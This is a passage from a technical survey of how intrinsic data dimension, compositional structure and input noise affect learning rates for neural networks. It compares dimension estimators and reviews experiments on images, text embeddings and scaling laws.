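We can treat the target as an average over randomly chosen waves, and a random sample of $W$ of them approximates the average with a squared error of order $C^2/W$ in any number of dimensions. A network with one hidden layer of $W$ units can do the same. It has about $WD$ weights, so fitting them to $n$ noisy examples costs about $WD/n$. The two terms balance at an error of order $C\sqrt{D/n}$, and halving it takes four times as many examples. (Nakada and Imaizumi list a rate of $n^{-1}$ for this class, which is faster than this balance gives.)

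The constant $C$ can still depend on the ambient dimension $D$. For the bell-shaped target $e^{-\|x\|^2/2}$, the integral is about $\sqrt D$, or 28 for MNIST, where $D = 784$. Making the bell ten times narrower makes the integral ten times larger. Nakada and Imaizumi also object that membership in the class requires more derivatives as $D$ grows, whereas Hölder smoothness can stay fixed.

Nagler and Langer combine structure in the target with structure in the inputs. In their model, the target is a composition of several layers of functions. Each component function has some smoothness $\beta \ge 1$ and receives inputs from a set of some dimension $d$, either because it uses few coordinates or because the earlier layers map the support to a low-dimensional set. The component with the largest ratio $d/\beta$ determines the rate. If its values are $d^*$ and $\beta^*$, the squared error of a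 suitable network is of order

$$\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{2\beta^*/(2\beta^* + d^*)}.$$

The proof approximates each component with its own network. An error in one layer slightly shifts the inputs of the next, so each network has to be accurate on the low-dimensional set and in a small neighbourhood of it. Because the components are Lipschitz, errors grow by at most a constant factor per layer.

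For example, a 784-pixel image can be split into 196 patches of four pixels. A Lipschitz function turns each patch into one number, and a function $h$ with smoothness 4 combines the 196 numbers into the output. If the images lie in a set of dimension 13, the inputs of $h$ also have dimension at most 13, because the first layer is Lipschitz and can't raise the dimension. The ratio of dimension to smoothness is $4/1 = 4$ for the patch functions and at most $13/4 = 3.25$ for $h$. The patch functions have the larger ratio, so they determine the rate, which is $n^{-1/3}$ up to logarithms.

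| Structure used | Largest $d/\beta$ | Rate | Sample growth needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 784 | $n^{-2/786}$ | about $2 \times 10^{118}$ |
| composition only | 49 | $n^{-2/51}$ | about 47 million |
| low dimension only | 13 | $n^{-2/15}$ | about 180 |
| both | 4 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 8 |

If the data were not low-dimensional, $h$ would have 196 free inputs and a ratio of 49. Without the composition, the target is only a Lipschitz function on a 13-dimensional set, which gives a ratio of 13. If $h$ were also only Lipschitz, its ratio would be 13 as well, and the composition would bring no improvement.

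The prefactor grows with the number of layers. With $\ell$ layers whose components have Lipschitz constant at most $C$, the proof approximates the components more finely by a factor of $\ell(C+1)^\ell$. For two layers and $C = 1$, this factor is 8, which at a ratio of 4 multiplies the number of cells by $8^4 = 4{,}096$. For ten layers with the same $C$ and ratio, the number of cells is multiplied by about $10^{16}$.

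Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025), in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations*, use a similar combination of assumptions for a practical problem. They want to estimate the effect of a medical treatment while correcting for information in images, using features that a trained network computes from the images. Their method works if the squared errors of two regressions fall faster than about $n^{-1/2}$. With an intrinsic dimension of 30, this requires a smoothness of more than 15, which they consider unreasonable, so they also assume that the target function is compositional.

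They do not assume an additive or sparse target, because the coordinates of learned features are arbitrary. The network's next layer can undo any rotation of the features, so there is no reason for training to favor one set of axes. A random rotation almost always destroys additivity or sparsity, but it doesn't change smoothness or intrinsic dimension. Nagler and Langer's model allows for a rotation, since its first layer can be the linear map that reverses it. Linear maps are arbitrarily smooth, so this extra layer does not slow the rate.

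## Data that lie near a low-dimensional set

Nearly all of these theorems assume that the inputs lie exactly in a low-dimensional set. But a camera sensor adds a small random error to every pixel. If these errors have a density in the 784-dimensional space, the support of the input distribution has positive volume, and its covering number grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^{784}$ for small $\varepsilon$. Its Minkowski dimension is therefore 784, however small the errors are. Once the camera rounds the pixels to 256 grey levels, the dimension drops to 0, as for every finite set. Neither number helps to predict a learning curve, because both describe the limit of small radii, and no real sample is large enough to approach that limit.

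### A thickened curve

Take a curve $\mathcal M$ of length 100 in the 784-dimensional cube, and let $\mathcal M^\rho$ be the set of all points within $\rho$ of it in the maximum norm. For $\varepsilon > \rho$, the rule for nearby sets gives

$$N_\infty(\varepsilon, \mathcal M^\rho) \le N_\infty(\varepsilon - \rho, \mathcal M) \le \left\lceil \frac{50}{\varepsilon - \rho} \right\rceil.$$

For $\varepsilon < \rho$, the thickened curve contains a full cube of side $2\rho$, and covering this cube alone takes $\lceil \rho/\varepsilon \rceil^{784}$ balls. The numbers for $\rho = 0.01$ are as follows.

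| Radius | Balls for the curve | Balls for the thickened curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | at most 500 | at most 556 |
| 0.03 | at most 1,667 | at most 2,500 |
| 0.02 | at most 2,500 | at most 5,000 |
| 0.009 | at most 5,556 | at least $10^{236}$ |

Nagler and Langer use the same kind of enlargement to explain why their approximation theorem assumes a covering bound at only one radius. If $N_\infty(\varepsilon, \mathcal M) \le C\varepsilon^{-d}$, then at every radius $\varepsilon \ge 3\rho$ the enlarged set can be covered by at most $(3/2)^d\,C\varepsilon^{-d}$ balls. The exponent is still $d$, but the constant grows by a factor of 195 when $d = 13$, which about doubles the error bound for a Lipschitz target.

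The noise begins to matter when the sample is large enough for the learner to use radii near $3\rho$. For a target with Lipschitz constant 1 on the curve, the error of the averaging method with cells of radius $r$ is roughly $r^2 + 50/(rn)$, so the best radius is about $(50/n)^{1/3}$. This radius falls to $3\rho = 0.03$ at about 1.9 million examples. With more data, the bound levels off near $\rho^2 = 0.0001$, because a radius below $\rho$ would require more cells than any dataset could fill. The estimate then captures how the target varies along the curve but misses its variation across the noise, which is at most of order $\rho$.

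When the clean inputs have a higher intrinsic dimension, noise starts to matter only at larger sample sizes. If covering them takes $(1/\varepsilon)^{13}$ balls, the best radius is $n^{-1/15}$, which falls to 0.03 only at about $7 \times 10^{22}$ examples. With MNIST's 60,000 images, the best radius would be 0.48. Every pixel could then be off by up to 0.16, or 41 of the 256 grey levels, and the covering bound would still have the exponent 13.

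These figures depend on the norm. An error of 0.01 in every pixel moves an image by 0.01 in the maximum norm but by 0.28 in the Euclidean norm. If all pixels change along the curve, the curve is also larger in the Euclidean norm, which offsets much of the increase in error. If only a few pixels change, the curve is not larger, and the set looks like a curve only when the Euclidean balls are much wider than 0.28.

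This can be too pessimistic for methods that compare distances. Independent errors with standard deviation 0.01 add about 0.157 on average to the squared distance between two images. For images at distance 10, the added amount has a standard deviation of about 0.28, which is small compared with the squared distance of 100. The order of an image's neighbours therefore stays mostly the same, unless their error-free squared distances are nearly equal.

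### Leaving out improbable inputs

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no tube around the clean set contains all the inputs. But the error is an average over inputs, so it can still be small when a learner predicts badly on a few of them. For a distribution $\mu$, let $N(\varepsilon, \mu, \tau)$ be the smallest number of balls of radius $\varepsilon$ whose union has probability at least $1 - \tau$.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Effective Minkowski Dimension of Deep Nonparametric Regression*, use this count in the maximum norm. Their *effective Minkowski dimension* $p$ is essentially

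$$p(r, \tau) = \frac{\log N(r, \mu, \tau)}{\log(1/r)},$$

without a limit. For targets and networks with values between $-1$ and 1, the squared error on an omitted input is at most 4, so omitting a fraction $\tau$ adds at most $4\tau$ to the approximation error. If $\tau < r^{4\beta}/4$, this is smaller than the error on the inputs that remain. Leaving out logarithms and constants, which can depend on $D$ and on the size of the covered region, they bound the error by

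$$\tau + r^{2\beta} + \frac{r^{-p}}{n}.$$

This is the usual balance, with $p$ in place of the dimension of the support. Earlier work by Alexander Cloninger and Timo Klock allowed the data to lie in a tube around a manifold, but the tube's radius could not exceed the manifold's reach. Zhang and colleagues do not assume a manifold or a tube.

Their main example is a Gaussian distribution that is much wider in some directions than in others. Suppose the inputs have 784 independent Gaussian coordinates with standard deviations $\frac12, \frac14, \frac18$ and so on. The support is the whole space. At radius 0.1, we keep the inputs whose first five coordinates are within five standard deviations of zero and whose other coordinates are all within 0.1 of zero. This leaves out about three inputs in a million. We only have to divide the first five coordinates, into 25, 13, 7, 4 and 2 intervals, so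 18,200 balls are enough and $p$ is at most 4.3. At radius 0.01, we have to divide eight coordinates, and the same construction gives $p \approx 5.4$.

Each halving of the radius makes one more coordinate relevant, so $p$ grows in proportion to $\log(1/r)$. At the best radius, $(2\beta + p)\log(1/r) = \log n$, so $p$ grows like $\sqrt{\log n}$. Zhang and colleagues prove that $p$ grows at this rate whenever the variances shrink exponentially. The resulting error bound falls more slowly than any fixed power of $1/n$ but faster than any power of $1/\log n$, until $p$ reaches $D$.

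If the variances shrink only like a power of the coordinate's index, the paper's bound on $p$ is of order $n^\gamma$ for some small $\gamma$. Because $n^\gamma$ eventually outgrows $\log n$, the rate $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+p)}$ then rises with the sample size until $p$ reaches $D$. In this case the theory helps only at moderate sample sizes, as the paper states.

### A tube around a manifold

Jiao, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Nonparametric Regression on Approximate Manifolds*, assume that the inputs have a density and lie within Euclidean distance $\rho$ of a compact $d$-dimensional manifold. Their network begins with the linear projection that they also use to reduce the prefactor. If the projection may change distances on the manifold by a fraction $\kappa$, it needs

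$$d_\kappa = O\!\left(\frac{d\,\log(D/\kappa)}{\kappa^2}\right)$$

dimensions, and the error is of order $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta + d_\kappa)}$ up to logarithms. The prefactor is polynomial in $D$ and $d_\kappa$ for fixed $\beta$ and $\kappa$.

The $\log D$ comes from the net on which the projection has to preserve distances. After rescaling, a projection from $D$ to $d_\kappa$ dimensions can stretch some directions by a factor of $\sqrt{D/d_\kappa}$. The net must be finer by about this factor to control the points between its centres, and this refinement adds a term of order $d \log D$ to its metric entropy. The projected dimension $d_\kappa$ has to grow in proportion to that entropy.

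This makes the exponent much worse. For a curve in 784 dimensions with $\kappa = 1/2$, setting the hidden constant to 1 gives $d_\kappa \approx 29$. Halving the bound for a Lipschitz target then takes about 53,000 times as many examples, compared with 2.8 times as many when the data lie exactly on the curve. A larger $\kappa$ reduces $d_\kappa$, but it also increases the factor $(1-\kappa)^{-2\beta}$ in the bound.

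The tube must also be thin. At the network size that balances the errors, $\rho$ can be at most of order $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d_\kappa)}$, up to factors that depend on the dimensions. The theorem therefore stops applying to data with a fixed amount of noise once the sample is large enough.

If the inputs lie exactly on the manifold, Jiao, Shen and colleagues use charts instead and obtain the exponent $2\beta/(2\beta+d)$, with a prefactor that is only linear in $D$. The prefactor also contains $(6/\tau)^{2d}$, where $\tau$ is now the reach. For $\tau = 1$ and $d = 13$, this factor is about $1.7 \times 10^{20}$.

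They attribute the extra logarithm for the tube to the tube's full dimension and leave open whether the logarithm can be removed. A later review by Jiao and colleagues lists this as open for the projection construction. Nagler and Langer's theorem does give the exponent $d$ for a tube, though without explicit constants, as long as the radius at which the network divides the inputs stays above $3\rho$.

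### How far the sample is from the population

Covers of most of the probability also determine how well a sample represents its distribution. The *Wasserstein distance* $W(\mu, \nu)$ between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn $\mu$ into $\nu$. Let $\mu_n$ be the distribution that gives weight $1/n$ to each of the $n$ sample inputs. By a duality theorem, $W(\mu, \mu_n)$ is also the largest difference between a function's mean under $\mu$ and its sample average, over all functions with Lipschitz constant 1.

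Richard Dudley showed in the late 1960s that this distance shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$ for suitable $d$-dimensional distributions. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) extended the result to a family of related distances. We can see where the rate comes from by cutting the support into cells of diameter at most $3^{-k}$ for $k = 1, \dots, m$, so that each partition refines the one before. If the support has dimension $d$, about $3^{kd}$ cells are enough at level $k$.

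1. If a cell has probability $p_i$, the fraction of the sample in it differs from $p_i$ by at most $\sqrt{p_i/n}$ on average. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these differences add up to at most $\sqrt{K/n}$ over $K$ cells.
2. To turn $\mu_n$ into $\mu$, correct the probabilities of the largest cells first, then those of the smaller cells inside them, and so on. The corrections at level $k$ move an amount of order $\sqrt{3^{kd}/n}$ over a distance of at most $3^{-(k-1)}$.
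3. After level $m$, any remaining probability only has to move within a cell of diameter $3^{-m}$.

Up to constants, the total is

$$3^{-m} + \sum_{k=1}^m 3^{-k}\sqrt{\frac{3^{kd}}{n}}.$$

For $d > 2$ the terms of the sum grow with $k$, so the last one determines its size. If we choose $m$ so that $3^{md} \approx n$, both parts are of order $n^{-1/d}$. Chaining gave the same exponent for the class of Lipschitz functions.

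Choosing the $n$ points more carefully cannot improve the exponent. If covering even a fixed fraction of the probability takes more than $n$ balls with radius of order $n^{-1/d}$, then balls of this radius around any $n$ points miss a fixed fraction of the probability, which must move at least this radius to reach the points.

If a cover omits a fraction $\tau$ of the probability and the space has diameter 1, the omitted part adds at most a constant multiple of $\tau$ to the distance. Weed and Bach therefore define the *Wasserstein dimension* as the infimum of the exponents $s > 2$ for which, as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, about $\varepsilon^{-s}$ balls of radius $\varepsilon$ cover all but a fraction $\varepsilon^{s/(s-2)}$ of the probability. It never exceeds the Minkowski dimension of the support when that dimension is at least 2. The earlier distribution, which gives probability $2^{-k}$ to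 the $k$-th rational point of the cube, has a support of Minkowski dimension $D$. Nearly all its probability lies on a number of points proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so its Wasserstein dimension is 2, the smallest value the definition allows.

This dimension is still defined by a limit, and any noise with a density raises it to $D$. Weed and Bach prove separate theorems for finite samples. One applies to inputs within $\rho$ of a set that needs at most $(3\varepsilon)^{-d}$ balls of diameter $\varepsilon$ at all small $\varepsilon$. The expected distance is then at most $C n^{-1/d}$ for $n \le (3\rho)^{-d}$. If the noise is unbounded but has Gaussian tails of width $\sigma$, the fast rate holds until $n$ is roughly $\sigma^{-d}$.

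The constant $C$ is at least 54 and the distance is at most 1, so the bound can be informative only when $n$ exceeds $54^d$. The permitted range includes such $n$ only if $\rho$ is below $1/162$. For noise of size 0.01, the bound is therefore uninformative in every dimension.

Their result for tight clusters has better constants. If the inputs lie in $m$ balls of radius $\rho$, the expected distance is at most $12\sqrt{m/n}$ when $n \le m/(2\rho)^2$. With ten clusters of radius 0.01, this holds up to 25,000 examples, where the bound is 0.24. Up to that sample size, the clusters behave like ten single points, even if each one fills a full-dimensional ball.

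### Regression rates that follow the probability

Chakraborty and Bartlett (2024), in *A Statistical Analysis for Supervised Deep Learning with Exponential Families*, prove a regression rate for ReLU networks that depends on where the probability lies. They object that the Minkowski dimension treats every part of the support alike, so a thinly populated region can determine the rate. In its place they use the *entropic dimension*

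$$\bar d = \limsup_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{\log N(\varepsilon, \mu, \varepsilon^{2\beta})}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

Omitting these inputs doesn't change the order of the error, because the omitted fraction $\varepsilon^{2\beta}$ matches the squared error of a Taylor polynomial at distance $\varepsilon$. With networks of suitable size, the squared error falls like $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+\bar d)}$ up to logarithms. The theorem also covers outputs other than a target plus Gaussian noise, including yes-or-no labels if the predicted probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

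For the distribution on the rational points, $\bar d = 0$ and the rate is nearly $1/n$. This agrees with the direct calculation for that example, whereas a theorem based on the support gives $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+D)}$. But this definition also fails when the inputs contain sensor noise. If the noisy inputs have a density bounded below on some small cube, Stone's lower bound applies there, so $\bar d$ can't be smaller than $D$. The entropic dimension handles improbable regions, but handling noise requires a radius that stays above the noise level, as in the definition of Zhang and colleagues.

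### Generative models

A generative model learns to produce new examples, such as images, that resemble its training data. Theorists often measure its error by the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of its outputs and that of the data. In *flow matching*, a network learns a velocity for every point and time, and the generator moves a sample of Gaussian noise along these velocities until it becomes an image.

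*Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett, 2026) shows that, with suitable settings, the error is of order $n^{-1/d} + n^{-1/2}$ with high probability, for every $d$ above the Wasserstein dimension. The result does not require the data to have a density or lie on a manifold. A 2024 bound for a related distance, which the paper cites, had the exponent $1/(D+5)$. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has $D = 49{,}152$, so halving the 2024 bound would take about $10^{14{,}798}$ times as many images. Halving the new bound would take 8,192 times as many if $d = 13$.

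Similar results already existed for other kinds of generator. Yang (2022) proved one in *Learning Distributions by Generative Adversarial Networks* for generators trained to fool a second network. In that result, the data concentrate around a set of low Minkowski dimension, and the rate depends on that dimension. Other groups have proved similar rates for diffusion models, which learn to remove noise step by step.

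A program that returns a randomly chosen training image has the same rate, since its output distribution is $\mu_n$. Following the velocities that minimise the flow-matching objective on a finite sample also reproduces the training images, slightly blurred because the process stops early. A bound of order $n^{-1/d}$ therefore can't distinguish a model that produces new images from one that copies its training images.

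## Measured dimensions and learning curves

To check these rates on real data, we need the dimension of the inputs and how fast a predictor's error falls. Practical estimators of the dimension use the distances between neighbours, because in high dimensions box counting gives too short a range of radii for fitting a slope. Box counting follows the definition of the Minkowski dimension: cover the sample with balls of several radii and fit a line to the counts on logarithmic axes. However, $n$ points never need more than $n$ balls. In 13 dimensions, halving the radius multiplies the count by about 8,000, so with 60,000 images the count goes from one ball to its maximum in about 1.2 halvings. In 40 dimensions, it does so in 0.4 of a halving.

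### Dimension from neighbours

Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel proposed the standard estimator in 2004. If the density is nearly constant around an input $x$, the expected number of other inputs within a small distance $t$ grows like $t^d$. Let $T_j$ be the distance from $x$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour. Each of the $k-1$ neighbours closer than $T_k$ then lies within $t$ of $x$ with probability $(t/T_k)^d$, so the logarithms of the ratios $T_k/T_j$ average about $1/d$. Inverting this average gives

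$$\hat m_k(x) = \frac{k-1}{\sum_{j<k}\,(\log T_k - \log T_j)}.$$

For small $k$ the local estimate is very noisy, and it tends to be too large because it is the reciprocal of a noisy average. At $k = 3$ its expected value is $2d$. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani therefore suggested averaging $1/\hat m_k(x)$ over all inputs and taking the reciprocal only at the end. Pope, Zhu and colleagues adopt this correction in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021). The method is usually called maximum likelihood.

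Elena Facco and colleagues simplified the idea in 2017 to the ratio of the two nearest distances, $\mu = T_2/T_1$. This ratio exceeds a value $m$ with probability $m^{-d}$, so $d$ can be read from the slope of a line on logarithmic axes. The method uses the smallest scale the sample offers, but it relies on differences in distance that shrink as $d$ grows. The median ratio is $2^{1/d}$, which is 1.41 on a surface, 1.055 in 13 dimensions and 1.017 in 40. Sharma and Kaplan (2020) tested the method in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* and found it fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions, with estimates usually too low beyond that.

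Local principal component analysis takes the neighbours of a point, finds the perpendicular directions in which they vary most, and counts the directions whose variance exceeds a threshold. On a flat $d$-dimensional piece, the count is $d$. The count depends on the threshold, curvature adds directions, and $k$ neighbours can't vary in more than $k-1$ directions.

### Small samples, curvature and noise

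With $n$ inputs in $d$ dimensions, the distance to the nearest neighbour is typically about $n^{-1/d}$ times the data's diameter. For 10,000 inputs, this is about half the diameter in 13 dimensions and 93% of it in 128. In 128 dimensions, neighbours are therefore hardly closer together than any other pair of inputs, so the data have no small neighbourhoods in which the density could be constant. The edges of the set then usually lower the dimension estimate.

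Pope and colleagues tested their estimator on images of dogs generated by BigGAN, a network that turns a list of 128 numbers into an image. Fixing all but a few of these numbers at zero limits the dimension of the resulting images, because the network is a Lipschitz map. The estimates for 10,000 images and $k = 20$ were as follows.

| Free numbers | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
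| Estimated dimension | 2.2 | 5.5 | 11.8 | 19.0 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 31.3 |

The true dimension can't exceed the number of free inputs, but the first four estimates do. Curvature is the likely reason, since a coiled wire looks like a surface when measured with wide enough balls. The estimates level off when there are many free inputs, so an estimate of 31 could come from either 64 or 128.

Adding noise raises the estimated dimension far less than it raises the dimension of the support. When Pope and colleagues added noise with 256 independent directions to CIFAR-10, the estimate at $k = 5$ rose only from 21 to 28. With 2,560 directions it was 197. They attribute the shortfall to a lack of samples. For predicting a learning curve, though, the apparent dimension may be more relevant than the limit at small distances, because a nearest-neighbour method with the same sample works at the same distances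 as the estimate.

### Images

Nakada and Imaizumi estimated the intrinsic dimension of MNIST and CIFAR-10 from 30,000 images each, using maximum likelihood, local principal components and expected simplex skewness. The last method uses the angles between neighbours as seen from their centre. These angles get closer to right angles as the dimension grows. Pope and colleagues compared their own estimates with those from the ratio method and two others. One of these, GeoMLE, fits a curve to maximum-likelihood estimates from neighbourhoods of different sizes to correct for curvature and uneven density. The other measures distances along a network of neighbours and compares them with distances on spheres.

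| Source and method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nakada and Imaizumi, local principal components | 37 | 9 |
| Nakada and Imaizumi, maximum likelihood | 13.12 | 25.84 |
| Nakada and Imaizumi, simplex skewness | 29.41 | 27.99 |
| Pope and colleagues, maximum likelihood, $k = 3$ | 7 | 13 |
| Pope and colleagues, maximum likelihood, $k = 20$ | 13 | 26 |
| Pope and colleagues, two nearest distances | 15 | 11 |
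| Pope and colleagues, GeoMLE | 25 | 96 |
| Pope and colleagues, graph distances | 7 | 7 |

All of these estimates are far below the number of pixels, but which dataset has the higher dimension depends on the estimator. Such differences matter for the learning rate. For a Lipschitz target, halving the error takes 45 times as many examples at $d = 9$ and about 33,000 times as many at $d = 28$.

For the other image sets, the maximum likelihood estimate of dimension with $k = 20$ is 19 for SVHN (house numbers), 23 for CIFAR-100, 26 for CelebA (faces), 36 for MS-COCO (everyday scenes) and 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 colour values each. With $k = 3$ the ImageNet estimate is 26, and Pope and colleagues report its dimension as between 26 and 43.

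Much of this range looks like an artefact of the calculation. On ideal data, the corrected estimator gives the same dimension for every $k$, but the published estimates rise roughly in proportion to $(k-2)/(k-1)$, which is 0.5 at $k = 3$ and 0.95 at $k = 20$. Dividing by this factor puts the MNIST values for the four published choices of $k$ between 13.5 and 14.7, and the ImageNet values between 45 and 52. The factor would arise if the code divided the sum of logarithms by $k-2$, which makes each local estimate unbiased, and then averaged the reciprocals of these estimates, which corrects the same bias again. If so, ImageNet's estimated dimension would be about 50.

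The estimates also depend on how the images are prepared. For pairs of ImageNet classes shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, Pope and colleagues estimated a dimension of only 15 to 22. A better check would use realistic images whose geometry is known. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, built such a benchmark from drawn shapes and photographs of objects, sampled densely along each transformation. They can compute its curvature, reach and volume almost exactly, and they describe general-purpose estimators as unreliable or hard to use on such data.

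### Text and internal representations

Researchers estimate the intrinsic dimension of text from the vectors that a language model computes, because text has no pixel values. *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (Havrilla and Liao, 2024) uses the final-layer vectors of tokens, the word pieces that a model processes. Its maximum likelihood estimates, with 20 neighbours, range from about 13 to 20. For one collection of text, the estimate rose from 15.6 to 20.0 when a model with 12.8 billion parameters replaced one with 410 million.

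Sharma and Kaplan found a dimension above 90 for the final layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, using the ratio method on 10,000 vectors from different texts. They suspect that maximum likelihood, which gave lower values in the later layers, underestimates the dimension. They found a dimension of about 7 within a single passage of 1,024 tokens, and concluded that one number may not describe the data at all scales. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports a dimension of about 20 to 25 for the sequences of internal states that language models pass through while reasoning, regardless of subject or model size.

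A low estimate of dimension doesn't show that the data form a manifold. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether the vectors that four language models assign to their tokens at the input form one. For each token, they counted the other tokens within radius $r$. The slope of this count against $r$ on logarithmic axes is the local dimension, which is about 53 around the token "#" in GPT-2. For a manifold without tight bends, the slope should stay constant at small radii. They also tested the weaker hypothesis that the vectors form a *fibre bundle*, for which the slope may fall as the radius grows but may not rise. A manifold thickened by noise behaves this way.

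At a significance level of 0.001, the tests rejected the manifold hypothesis at some tokens in all four models and the fibre bundle hypothesis in three of them. A rejection can also mean that the set bends too sharply for the radii used. Either possibility is a problem for error bounds that rely on charts. Bounds that use only covering numbers still apply, because they allow a set to have pieces of different dimensions.

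The estimators can fail on highly symmetric data. Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Symmetry without a manifold*, study networks that learn to add whole numbers modulo a prime $p$. In the exact solution, each of the vectors for the $p$ numbers has its two nearest neighbours at the same distance, like equally spaced points on a circle. The ratio $\mu$ is then always 1, and the estimate is undefined. Adding noise of size $\epsilon$ gives a finite estimate, but one that grows like $1/\epsilon$. For one trained network, the method gave a dimension of 68 for vectors with only 64 coordinates. The same problem affects any experiment that records responses at equally spaced settings of a symmetric stimulus.

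### Learning speed in controlled experiments

Nakada and Imaizumi trained four-layer networks on inputs spread evenly over spheres of dimension 4, 16, 64 and 100, always in $D = 128$ coordinates. The outputs had noise of variance 0.1, and the target had smoothness $\beta = 2$. The error was lower for the smaller dimensions, and it fell faster for dimensions 4 and 16 than for 64 and 100.

This agrees with the theory, but the sample sizes ran only from 100 to 1,000. At the rate $n^{-4/(4+d)}$, the error would fall over that range by a factor of 3.2 for $d = 4$, 1.6 for $d = 16$, 1.14 for $d = 64$ and 1.09 for $d = 100$. The experiment could hardly distinguish $d = 64$ from $d = 100$. A sphere of dimension $d$ lies in a flat subspace of dimension $d+1$, so the result doesn't show whether the networks benefit from the dimension of a curved set or just from the small number of directions it occupies.

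In another experiment, they added Gaussian noise of variance 0.01 to MNIST images in up to 100 directions and trained on 100 to 500 examples. For each noise level they fitted a line to the logarithm of the error against $\log n$.

| Noise directions | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted exponent | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Learning generally slows as noise directions are added, though not at every step. Nakada and Imaizumi's fits use eight of ten training runs, excluding the two with the largest errors. If the noisy images had an effective dimension of at least 100, the exponent for a Lipschitz target would be below 0.02 in magnitude, compared with 0.13 for 13 dimensions. The measured change is much smaller. One reason is that the noise is small relative to the distances between images. In 100 directions it moves an image by about 1, whereas MNIST images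 are typically about 10 apart.

Pope and colleagues varied the intrinsic dimension of BigGAN images by changing how many of the generator's input numbers were free to vary, and trained a standard image classifier to tell two dog breeds apart. With more free numbers, the classifier needed more examples to reach the same accuracy. Changing the image size from 16 to 256 pixels per side made almost no difference. However, they resized the images by nearest-neighbour interpolation, so the larger images consist mostly of copied pixels. Copying every pixel equally often multiplies all distances by the same factor, so this is nearly as easy a test of independence from the ambient dimension as appending zeros.

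The pattern was less regular on real images. For pairs of classes from MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the number of examples needed mostly rose with the estimated dimension, but some learning curves crossed at small sample sizes. The best accuracies that Pope and colleagues list for whole datasets also depend on more than dimension. CIFAR-10 has a slightly higher estimated dimension than CIFAR-100, but the best accuracy was 99.4% on CIFAR-10 and 93.5% on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes.

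### Entangled classes

Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *The Effect of Manifold Entanglement and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Learning*, distinguished the effect of dimension from that of the shape of the boundary between two classes. They define *entanglement* as the number of connected flat pieces needed to separate the classes. In their first experiment, the classes are two intertwined spirals, and a larger rotation angle makes them more entangled. They raised the intrinsic dimension from 1 to as much as 11 by appending random coordinates that carry no information about the class, and raised the ambient dimension by appending zeros. They then mixed all the coordinates with a random rotation.

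In one study, researchers counted the examples a network needed to reach a given accuracy on data shaped like entangled spirals, and fitted regression models to the results. Entanglement had by far the largest effect, and the ambient dimension had no significant effect. The intrinsic dimension mattered only when the spirals were strongly entangled. The researchers obtained similar results with a staircase-shaped boundary and with real images.

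The size of a regression coefficient depends on the units, and it isn't obvious how to compare a unit of rotation with an extra dimension. But the theory of Lipschitz targets would lead us to expect the interaction. To keep Kpotufe's lower bound fixed for a target with Lipschitz constant $L$, $n$ has to grow like $L^d$. When the classes are close together, the target must be steep, and each extra dimension multiplies the required sample by $L$.

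The two explanations, entanglement and intrinsic dimension, are hard to tell apart on real images. Kienitz and colleagues get the same order for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), SVHN and CIFAR-10 whether they sort them by entanglement, measured by how badly a linear classifier does, or by dimension estimates from Pope and colleagues.

### Learned embeddings

In *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) estimated the dimension of trained networks' embeddings, or internal vectors. For five image classifiers of different depths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they estimated the dimension of the final-layer embeddings separately for each class. Classes with a higher dimension tended to have a larger gap between training and test error. Among large pretrained models for images and for language, those with a lower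 final-layer dimension tended to have higher test accuracy.

They explain this with a bound of order $n^{-1/d}$, based on the Wasserstein distance between a sample of embeddings and their distribution. The bound treats the trained network as fixed. For a fixed predictor with bounded losses, Hoeffding's inequality already gives a gap of order $n^{-1/2}$ in every dimension. The theorem leaves out the effect of choosing the network to fit the training data, which is what needs explaining. A low final-layer dimension could also result from successful training, since a network that separates the classes well may map each class to a tight cluster.

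Yu and colleagues also narrowed the third layer of a six-layer network from 100 units to 10. This steadily lowered the dimension of the network's embeddings, but the gap didn't shrink steadily. Their upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant rose at the same time, and they suggest that this offset the benefit of the lower dimension.

*The Geometric Wall* (2026) tests sparse autoencoders, networks that reconstruct a vector from a few learned features, on 150 synthetic manifolds in 128 coordinates. Each manifold's dimension is known exactly, and dimension and curvature are controlled separately. The test compares dimension with the rate at which reconstruction error falls as the network gets wider, so it tests the approximation side of the theory, not the learning rate.

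### Scaling laws

A *neural scaling law* describes a network's test loss as a power of its number of parameters, $W^{-\alpha_W}$, or of the sample size, $n^{-\alpha_n}$. Sharma and Kaplan derive the first exponent by cutting a $d$-dimensional set into about $W$ pieces of side $s = W^{-1/d}$. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, and a linear function approximates a smooth target on each piece to within order $s^2$. The squared error is therefore of order $s^4$, which gives

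$$\alpha_W \approx \frac4d.$$

This is the approximation rate $W^{-2\beta/d}$ at $\beta = 2$. They expect the exponent to be at least $4/d$, because a target with a simple structure may be easier to approximate.

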